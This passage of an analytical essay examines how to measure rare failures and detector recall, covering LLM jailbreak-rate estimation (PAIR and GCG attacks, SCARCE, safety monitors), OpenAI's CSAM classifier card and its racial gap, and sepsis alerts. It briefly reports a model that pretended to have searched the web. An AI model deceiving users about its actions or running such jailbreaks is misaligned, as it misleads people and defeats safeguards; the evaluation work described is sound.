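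Two adjustments keep the altered model close to the real one. The researchers can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, so that the altered model can still produce anything the real one might. They can also use the altered model for only the opening and the real model for the rest, so that the weight stops changing after the switch. They test combinations of these settings on a tenth of the questions and choose the combination that best matches the real model's harmful answers.

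Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per question generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across the tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for the same accuracy, and 500 were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000.

The check against ordinary sampling is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 answers. The comparison left out questions for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. Some published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. No feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm that estimate.

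That figure also depends heavily on wording. When another model rephrased the question as a request for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling also shows that wording matters. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 100 questions, and 11% of the questions produced a harmful answer. With the riskiest of 25 rewordings, 61% did. A very low estimate for one wording therefore doesn't predict how often the model will fail when thousands of people ask in their own words.

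They also accurately predicted the worst risk among 70% of the reworded questions from the risks measured on the other 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk of a new subject would be harder.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings and a second AI model to decide which answers are harmful. Yang and colleagues point out that it also needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if the failure is rare enough. Their method instead trains the altered model toward a related signal. If the failure is an AI agent deleting important data, for example, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion, but the events were simpler than real harms and the models were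 small. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 answers from the older of the two models typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for so few answers, but a company would still not know whether to expect one failure a week or two a day.

### A cascade through embeddings

SCARCE uses subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If one sample in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a stricter one, and so on, five steps lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. At each step, the method keeps the samples above the threshold and makes small random changes to them, accepting only changes that leave them above it. Wang and colleagues calculate that the method needs about 100,000 samples for such an event, whereas simple sampling would need 10 million for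 an error of 10%.

The cascade needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failing. Nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to a jailbreak, though engineers can often write one for how close a bridge is to failing. Wang and colleagues compute their score from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text. They pass each response through Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, and compress its embedding from 4,096 numbers to 64. Their best score measures a response's position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

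They tested this on 40,320 exchanges from about 2,000 requests, roughly half of them harmful. A second language model rewrote each request over 20 turns to get past the target model's refusals, an attack known as PAIR. An exchange counted as a jailbreak if Llama Guard gave it more than an 80% chance of being unsafe. To represent a service where attackers are rare, the researchers multiplied the attack's success rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 user in 1,000. They did not model how real users behave.

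SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%. But those rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the result doesn't establish that SCARCE is accurate to within 3%. Llama Guard supplied both the embeddings and the verdicts, so any harm it didn't recognise, such as a threat in a private code, would not count as a failure.

### From flags to failures

A high score is an imperfect sign of a jailbreak, so SCARCE corrects for the errors with precision and recall. The correction comes from calculating one quantity, the share of all items that are both flagged and harmful, in two ways:

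share flagged and harmful = flag rate × precision

share flagged and harmful = failure rate × recall

The right-hand sides must be equal, and dividing by recall gives

failure rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

In the chatbot example, the detector flags 1,000 of 10 million conversations, a flag rate of 0.0001. Precision is 6% and recall is 60%:

0.0001 × 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.00001

That is 1 harmful conversation in 100,000, or 100 a day, as in the original example.

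If recall is really 30%, the same calculation gives a failure rate of 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. There are then 200 harmful conversations a day, and the detector misses 140 of them instead of 40. Halving recall doubles the failure rate and multiplies the misses by 3.5 without changing the reviewers' log.

The identity is exact, but someone has to supply the recall. It can also work in reverse, since a reliable failure rate from another source would reveal recall:

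recall = flag rate × precision ÷ failure rate

An estimate that already relies on an assumed recall can't serve as that source.

### Whether the measured recall still applies

SCARCE measures precision and recall once on labelled examples and applies them to a larger population. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is exact only if both figures stay the same in that population. They argue that this holds when harmless content scores far below the threshold, which they say is normal for scores like theirs.

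This argument supports claims about precision better than claims about recall. If harmless content rarely scores near the threshold, adding more of it produces few false alarms. But recall depends on how harmful content scores, and a new kind of attack can score below the threshold regardless of how harmless content scores. In the chatbot example, the argument fails even for precision, because 94% of the flagged conversations are harmless.

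Precision can also fall substantially if even a few harmless messages cross the threshold. About half the requests in the test data were harmful, but the simulated service might have one attacker in 1,000 users. Wang and colleagues calculate that, at that ratio, the estimated failure rate would be double the true one if harmless messages crossed the threshold one-thousandth as often as attacks did.

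SCARCE's estimate can be too low when attackers use a new attack. In their own experiment, the researchers applied the score and threshold from PAIR to GCG, an attack that adds computer-optimised text to a request. With 1 attacker in 1,000 users, the true rate was 7.6 jailbreaks per 100,000. SCARCE estimated 4.4, or 42% too low, using the precision and recall measured on PAIR, and 7.8 after the researchers measured both again on GCG.

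The new measurement corrected the estimate because it used labelled examples of the new attack, including ones that scored below the threshold. A company running a detector on private conversations lacks those examples, so its recall figure can go out of date without the company noticing.

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence and under some technical assumptions, the cascade's estimate is at most 20 times too high. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can be too low, although underestimates matter more for safety. It also takes the precision and recall as given, so it doesn't cover errors in them.

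### A model's failures and a detector's misses

Even a perfect estimate from either method would not show how often a detector misses real users' dangerous conversations, which is the rate a company's escalation rule depends on. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model answers a given question harmfully, and Wang and colleagues estimate how often attacks succeed in an assumed population. A model that refused every harmful request would have a failure rate of zero, but the detector could still miss users who were planning violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages were a warning sign whether ChatGPT refused or complied.

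Multiplying a model's failure rate by the detector's miss rate gives the rate at which both fail only if the detector works equally well whether the model refuses or complies. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports evidence against that assumption. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, five monitors caught refused harmful requests 1.1 to 3.2 times as often as answered ones. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a detector catches 80% of those but only 25% of the rest, the detector's overall recall is 74.5%, but it misses three-quarters of the harmful requests that the model answers.

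The choice of inputs matters as much as the method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also uses a cascade, which works without access to a model's internals. It estimates how often models respond to prompts generated from random numbers with extremely long or repetitive text. The paper states that its results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often these failures happen in use.

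OpenAI has come closer to real use by testing new models on real ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) removed identifying details from the conversations and had a new model write the next reply. It covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of five of the rate after release, but the forecast for a model that used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web was 21 times too low. Rare failures remain difficult, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Another AI model grades the replies, so the forecasts also leave out any misbehaviour that the grader fails to recognise.

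Importance sampling can measure a detector's recall directly if it selects real conversations for people to label. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) describes a method that, like Pinterest's, picks likely harmful items more often and weights them accordingly, but also updates its choices after each batch of labels.

With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to guess how likely a real person is to write a particular message, because the evaluator sets each conversation's chance of selection and so knows its weight. But as with stratified sampling, harmful conversations that the selection model scores as almost certainly harmless will be missing from most samples, like answer B in the second altered model.

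## OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Sampling and planted tests need harmful items that someone may lawfully hold and can bear to look at. Possessing images of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material or CSAM, is a crime in most countries. Companies that make CSAM detectors had published almost nothing about how well the detectors work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for CSAM, free to organisations it approves. It also published a model card, OpenAI (2026), a document describing how a model was built and tested and where it fails. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software and helped OpenAI launch the tool, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

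### Known images and new ones

Companies look for child abuse images in two ways. The older way is hash matching. After an analyst confirms that an image shows abuse, software computes a short numerical fingerprint of it, called a hash, and adds the hash to a shared list. Platforms then compute the hash of every upload and check it against the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such material, has shared more than nine million hashes, according to researcher Vera Wilde's opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*.

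A rule that sends every match to a person resembles the payment rule described earlier, because a computer can check the condition directly. Testers with lawful access to the listed images can also measure how often the matching fails. But a new image has no fingerprint on any list, so even perfect matching misses it. Suppose people upload 100 abusive images to a service in a month, of which 70 are copies of listed images and 30 are new. Perfect matching finds 70, a recall of 70%. If people then also upload 70 new AI-generated images a month, recall falls to 70 out of 170, or 41%, although the list and the software work as before.

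NCMEC also has a list devoted to AI-generated images, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. The list can include only images that someone has already found, and a generator can make a new one in seconds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok, X's chatbot, produced 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. "Sexualised" is a broader category than CSAM, but the estimate indicates how fast new material can appear.

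The other way is to use a classifier, which estimates from an image's content how likely it is to show abuse, whether or not anyone has seen the image before. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of building one. Some developers train a model on confirmed abuse images, which requires the cooperation of an organisation allowed to hold them. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, so they don't need the illegal images. The second method misses abuse that doesn't fit those two signals. A safety engineer choosing a product usually can't find out which method its maker used.

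OpenAI had used both matching and classifying for some time. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching uploads against hashes from its own staff and from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and running Thorn's classifier to look for new material. The company also wrote that its staff report "all instances of CSAM" to NCMEC. It can report only the instances it finds, and according to the same statement, human experts review material only when a classifier flags it.

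### The test behind the card

NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the new classifier on data from past cases, under controlled access. Outside researchers Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's model card gives substantial detail on how precision trades off against recall. The card covers photographs and AI-generated images, and breaks down performance by estimated age, race and sex. According to ROOST, the main weaknesses OpenAI admits are that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

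The card also explains that precision can be much lower on real uploads than on a test set because abusive images are much rarer among real uploads. Rarity lowered precision in the same way in the chatbot example. A classifier that flags 85% of abusive images and one in 1,000 harmless ones has a precision of 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but only 0.8% on 10 million uploads that include 100 abusive images. Recall is 85% in both cases because it is measured only on abusive images, though it would change with a different mix of those images.

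Images from past cases are all images that somebody found. If police, users or earlier detectors tend to find certain kinds of abuse image, the test will overrepresent those kinds, and recall on the test will probably be higher than recall on everything people upload.

Wilde goes further and argues that nobody can establish a detector's accuracy on new material in advance, even in principle, because there are no known answers to check against for images no one has seen. This seems too strong. Images that OpenAI kept out of training are new to the classifier, so its recall on them is evidence of how it handles unfamiliar examples of familiar kinds. Wilde's argument is stronger for unfamiliar kinds. As Internet Policy Review recounts, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found how to estimate the share of a population that belongs to categories absent from a sample. Their estimate is the share of the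 sample whose category appears exactly once. If 20 images out of 1,000 are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of all images belong to kinds that the sample missed. But the method can't identify those kinds, and it assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders change their behavior to avoid detection.

### Recall for different children

Rodriguez and colleagues report from OpenAI's card that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the images in the first group and between 9.7% and 15.5% in the others, which made it about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child.

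Overall recall can hide nearly all of this disparity. Suppose one abuse image in ten shows a Black child, and recall is 61.3% for those images and 88% for the rest. Overall recall is then 85.3%, close to the 88% for the other images, but images of Black children account for 26% of the misses. On a service where three in ten abuse images showed Black children, the same classifier would have an overall recall of 80%.

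An escalation rule doesn't correct the difference, because it applies only to flagged images. A company can keep its promise that a trained person reviews every flagged image while an image of a Black child has a 39% chance of never reaching the reviewer. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which announces the new tools, describes the aim for parents as technology that helps keep children safe "with people in control". People can control what happens to an image only after the software finds it, and on these figures, whether it does depends partly on the child's race.

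The size of the gap on real services is less certain. Rodriguez and colleagues say their warning applies only if the test set is realistic, and they note that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the group was tiny. If the test had included only 100 images tagged as Black and the classifier had flagged 61, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 71%, still far below 84.5%. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as the children's ages or the kind of image. Comparing similar kinds of images across groups would help OpenAI find out whether to seek more training data or look for another cause.

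Separate figures for race and age can also hide even lower recall for children who belong to two groups with low recall. Recall is lower for the youngest children and for Black children, so it could be below 61% for very young Black children.

A company that knows about such a gap can add other safeguards for the images its classifier handles badly, or send more of them to human reviewers, as François and colleagues suggest. Lowering the threshold for everyone would also find more images of Black children, but it would also cause more false alarms in every group.

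### Half the flags, about as many abuse images

OpenAI gave most prominence to a different result, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). From an evaluation on images users had uploaded, the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

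These are two descriptions of one result. If the number of abusive images stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision must rise by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.9

The improvement is valuable. It roughly halves the number of images that reviewers have to open, and most of the images it spares them are other people's innocent pictures. But it doesn't reveal recall. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, and the new one flags 520, of which 100 are abusive. The same result could come from any of these situations:

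| Abusive images among all uploads | Missed by each tool | Recall of each tool |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 91% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10% |

OpenAI measured *relative recall*, the number of abusive images one detector finds divided by the number another finds. The unknown total number of abusive images cancels out, so a company can calculate relative recall from flagged images alone. A relative recall of about 1 means that the new tool is about as sensitive as the old one, but it doesn't measure how sensitive either tool is. Because OpenAI reviews only what a classifier flags, no reviewer saw the images that both tools missed.

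"Roughly" and "about" also leave some room. If "about twice" covers anything from 1.8 to 2.1 times, the new tool could be finding anywhere from 6% fewer abusive images than the old one to 9% more. A company that halves its false alarms can either leave its reviewers with less work, which is the option the 48% figure describes, or lower the threshold until they are as busy as before and find more abuse.

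Three companies that tried the classifier early each reported a different measure of its performance. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, a service for running AI image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure is the precision of the high-confidence flags only, so it doesn't measure recall.

The video company invideo AI found that one flagged case in four led to a ban. This is less direct evidence about precision, since a ban depends on the company's policy as well as the image. It doesn't contradict fal's 72%, because the companies have different users and counted different outcomes.

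SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure has the form of recall, but its meaning depends on how SafetyKit collected the cases. If another detector found them, 90% is the share of that detector's finds that OpenAI's classifier also caught, and the figure leaves out drawings that both detectors missed. It also covers only drawings and animations, so it doesn't measure recall on photographs.

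### Two detectors and the images both miss

A company with two detectors can estimate how many images both missed if it also counts how many both found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If four-fifths of a second catch carry marks, the first catch probably included about four-fifths of the fish in the lake.

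Suppose that detector A finds 80 abusive images in a collection, detector B finds 75, and 60 of these are the same images. The calculation has three steps:

1. Of the 75 images that B found, A also found 60, or 80%.
2. If A does equally well on the images that B missed, A's recall is 80% overall.
3. A found 80 images, so the total is 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100.

The shorter formula is

estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both

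which gives 80 × 75 ÷ 60 = 100. Together the detectors found 95 different images, so about 5 escaped both. B's recall is 75%. Reviewers have to label only flagged images, a great advantage when the images are illegal and distressing.

The estimate depends on the second step, which assumes that the detectors err independently, so that an image A misses is no harder for B than any other. Suppose the collection really contains 200 abusive images. Half are of kinds that both detectors can recognise, and among these A finds 80, B finds 75 and both find 60, as before. The other half are of a kind that neither can recognise. The counts don't change, so the estimate is still 100, and A's recall appears to be 80% when it is really 40%.

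A weaker shared blind spot has the same effect on a smaller scale. If each detector independently found 20 of the 100 difficult images, A would have 100 finds, B would have 95, and they would share 64. The estimated total would be 148 instead of 200, and A's recall would appear to be 67% instead of 50%. In general,

estimated total ÷ true total = (recall of A × recall of B) ÷ share that both find

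When the detectors tend to find the same images, the share that both find is larger than the product of their recalls. The estimated total is then too low and the estimated recall too high. More data doesn't correct this bias, and the usual margin of error, about 6 images either way in the first example, accounts only for random variation.

Detectors of abuse images are likely to share blind spots. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new material, and only a few organisations hold confirmed images on which to train one. Two models trained on the same clearinghouse's past cases will tend to miss the kinds of image those cases lack. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a classifier trained on the British police's image database would perform quite differently, which would make it better to pair with OpenAI's than a second one trained on NCMEC's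 data. A tool that combines nudity and age detection might also pair well with OpenAI's classifier. But two detectors that specialise in different kinds of image overlap so little that the estimated total comes out too high, the opposite of the error caused by shared blind spots.

OpenAI has already compared two detectors on the same uploads, so one more number from that comparison would give a first estimate of recall. If each tool found 100 abusive images, the result would depend on how many they both found:

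| Found by both tools | Estimated total | Estimated recall of each tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 111 | 90% |
| 60 | 167 | 60% |
| 30 | 333 | 30% |

The estimate would probably be too high, for the reasons above, but a low one would still be informative. The overlap would also show whether OpenAI would lose anything by replacing the old tool with the new one. If each tool found 100 images and only 60 were found by both, running both would find 140, and switching to the new tool would miss 40 that the old one caught.

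Fingerprint lists could provide a more independent check. Investigators keep adding images they find by other means, such as on seized computers. A company that stored each upload's fingerprint and the classifier's result could check later additions to the list against its old uploads. If 50 newly listed images had passed through the service and the classifier had flagged 30 of them at the time, its recall on those images would be 60%. No employee would have to open the images to measure this. The company would have to leave out images that were on the list only because of its own reports, since counting them would inflate the measured recall. It would also have to keep fingerprints of everybody's uploads, which many users would reasonably dislike.

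### Who may look at the images

According to OpenAI, American law prohibits testing an AI model's defences with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, so nobody can test this classifier with invented cases, as Common Sense Media did with invented teenagers. OpenAI also tells developers who use its general moderation tools never to submit known CSAM, so they can't test those tools with known examples.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged uploads would show directly how much the classifier misses, but abuse images are so rare that reviewers would have to open hundreds of thousands of private pictures, nearly all of them innocent. Seeing the few abuse images can harm the reviewers. Organisations that want the free classifier must already have a process for reviewing what it flags and reporting it to NCMEC, which many small companies have never been able to build.

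Investigators can also handle only a limited number of referrals. Wilde describes a cybercrime unit in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, whose 13 prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, more than 1,100 each. In 2024 the unit declined to open around 2,300 investigations because criminals had posted abuse images from hijacked accounts. The detectors had apparently been right about the images, but the account holders had done nothing wrong, and a prosecutor had to read each referral to find that out.

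The same unit has studied classifiers for searching seized devices, which are tuned to miss as little as possible. It found false-positive rates of 5% to 7%. That may be tolerable on a suspect's computer, but on a service with 10 million uploads a day it would mean at least half a million daily false alarms. A platform therefore has to use a stricter threshold than an investigator does, and accept more misses.

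François and colleagues propose a way to test classifiers despite the ban on possession. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a secure set of verified images, developers would submit their models, and the body would return the results, broken down by type of image and by group. Buyers could then compare classifiers on the same images for the first time. The set would not cover kinds of abuse that nobody has found, and its mix of images would still differ from that on any particular platform. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools.

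Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that publishing the card does advance child safety, but they expect OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and show improvement. Their praise is not entirely disinterested, because one of the five, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, whose review software connects to the new classifier. They did, however, publicise the worst figure in the card. They add that other developers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers protect Black children better or worse. François and colleagues had earlier called this a tragedy of first movers, because the first company to publish imperfect results has no rival's figures to compare them with. For now, a buyer comparing products can hold the 61% against OpenAI but has no equivalent figure for its competitors.

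## A hospital sepsis alert checked against later diagnoses

Hospitals can find many of a detector's misses without sampling unflagged cases, because a patient whose illness the software missed usually gets worse until someone diagnoses it. This is true of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival.

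The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical-records software sold by Epic Systems. Several times an hour, it calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, clinicians get an alert.

### The 2021 check

In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, University of Michigan researchers compared the scores with later diagnoses for 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. They counted a patient as having sepsis after the patient met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or after the patient received a relevant diagnosis code and showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

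| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, yet its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. With 2,552 sepsis cases, the margin of error for recall is less than two percentage points. The hospital's tests and diagnoses had already identified the misses, so nobody had to reread the 31,484 unflagged records.

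Epic's information sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A test using the same definition wouldn't penalise the model for missing patients whom clinicians also missed.

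Epic disputed the findings. It argued that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Doctors and nurses, Epic said, would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. But raising the threshold can't increase recall, so it wouldn't reduce the number of missed cases. The study's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

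Epic's better argument concerned 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. According to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic said the model was meant for patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and could identify some up to four hours before clinicians did. Those 183 patients might have benefited, but they were 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each of them. Epic (2021) later publicised an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. An alert can help the patients it flags even if it misses most of the others, so this result is compatible with low recall.

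### Recall with a deadline

An alert that arrives after a doctor has started treating sepsis adds little, so a useful measure of recall needs a deadline:

timely recall = harmful cases flagged before the deadline / all harmful cases

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, compared several deadlines using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They kept the alert threshold at 6.

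| Scores counted | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a related test or treatment | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

The deadline alone reduced recall from 79% to 20%. In the last row, precision is close to the prevalence of sepsis, so a flagged patient was hardly more likely to have sepsis than the average patient.

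In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can indicate sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that other data may also have reflected that suspicion. Crediting the model with detecting those cases would be a mistake similar to a social network crediting its classifier with detecting posts that users had already reported.

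Copying doctors doesn't explain the whole decline, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can train the model on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

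Those adoption figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version was clearly better, with precision of 13% to 26% at 60% recall, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and fell by just one to three points when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted.

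Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold separately at each site to produce 60% recall, and the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different recall. The 60% figure also excludes the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic considers the model's scores unreliable at that stage. Counting those patients as misses would lower recall to between 42% and 54%, though some were probably so visibly ill that nobody needed an alert.

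Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing its scores to clinicians. At one threshold, it flagged 21% of 198,494 visits, with a recall of 82% and a median warning time of 3.4 hours. The same records contained 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under the definition used in American hospital quality reports. They found no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, but AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a clinician ordered a lactate test.

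Another silent trial, at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, shows how much the deadline still matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that the model flagged 650 of 1,049 sepsis cases before onset. Half of the warnings came at least 2 hours ahead, three-quarters at least 45 minutes and a quarter at least 5 hours. Those figures give a different recall for each deadline:

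| Warning required before onset | Recall |
|---|---|
| Any | 62% |
| 45 minutes | 46% |
| 2 hours | 31% |
| 5 hours | 15% |

Even five hours may be too short. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

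Staff also have to respond to an alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden, but an early false alarm can then silence a useful later warning. Tuttle and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and found that simulating an eight-hour mute lowered AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53.

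### What follow-up by outcome requires

Checking a detector against later outcomes measures its recall correctly only if every harm eventually surfaces, someone can link each harm to the detector's record, and the alert itself prevents none of them. Hospitals can easily link a diagnosis to the detector's score because both are usually in the same patient record, but they can lose track of a patient who goes home and falls ill elsewhere.

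Hospital records don't identify every case of sepsis. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition to records, it requires a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not count patients who never received treatment. Suppose that 100 patients have sepsis and clinicians eventually treat 90 of them. If the model flagged 60 of those 90 and only 2 of the other 10, measured recall would be 60/90, or 67%, while true recall would be 62/100, or 62%. The untreated patients are probably harder for the model to detect, since it was trained on cases that clinicians had treated.

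Prevention can distort measured recall much more. Suppose that 100 patients would develop sepsis without any alerts, and the model flags 60 of them in time. If treatment then prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60, the hospital records only 70 cases, of which the model flagged 30. Measured recall is 43%, although the model flagged 60% of the patients who would have developed sepsis without alerts.

| Flagged cases prevented | Cases recorded | Recorded cases that were flagged | Measured recall |
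|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 30 of 60 | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| 54 of 60 | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| 60 of 60 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A hospital that trusted the last row would switch off an alert that had saved 60 people from sepsis. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the distortion grows as clinicians act on more alerts and as their treatment works better. In one of their simulations, measured recall was about 40% below its true value after the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points.

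The number of misses stays at 40 in every row, because an alert can't prevent harm to someone it never flagged. Ansari and colleagues use this to correct the estimate. In terms of case counts, their formula is

recall = 1 − misses / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

With 40 misses, 70 recorded cases and 30 prevented ones, recall is 1 − 40/100, or 60%. The hospital has to estimate the 30 prevented cases from how many extra patients clinicians treated because of the alerts and how well the treatment works. If clinicians treated 600 more patients and treatment lowered each one's risk by 5 percentage points, it prevented 30 cases. If the true reduction was only 2 points, it prevented 12, and recall was 51%. The effect of treatment is hard to estimate because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, and the records may not contain everything that influenced the decision.

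Alerts can also make measured recall too high. A clinician who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help a doubtful case meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The case then counts as one the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests that it created few extra cases. But the new version replaced an older alert that might already have been adding cases in the same way.

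A silent trial avoids both distortions because clinicians never see the scores. The 2021 study largely avoided them too by excluding hospitalisations in which alerts could have reached staff, so successful prevention doesn't explain the low recall it found. Turning off an alert is harder to justify once clinicians rely on it, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently. Ansari and colleagues describe a compromise in which the hospital withholds alerts from a random group of patients, but warn that this could put those patients at risk.

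### A suicide-risk alert in a chatbot

If a company tried to check a suicide-risk alert, such as ChatGPT's alerts to parents, against later outcomes, it would have trouble with all three requirements. It would never learn of many harms. Someone who survives an attempt at home may tell nobody, and a coroner may be unable to establish whether a death was suicide. Many people in serious danger never make an attempt, so no later event would confirm a correct flag on their conversations.

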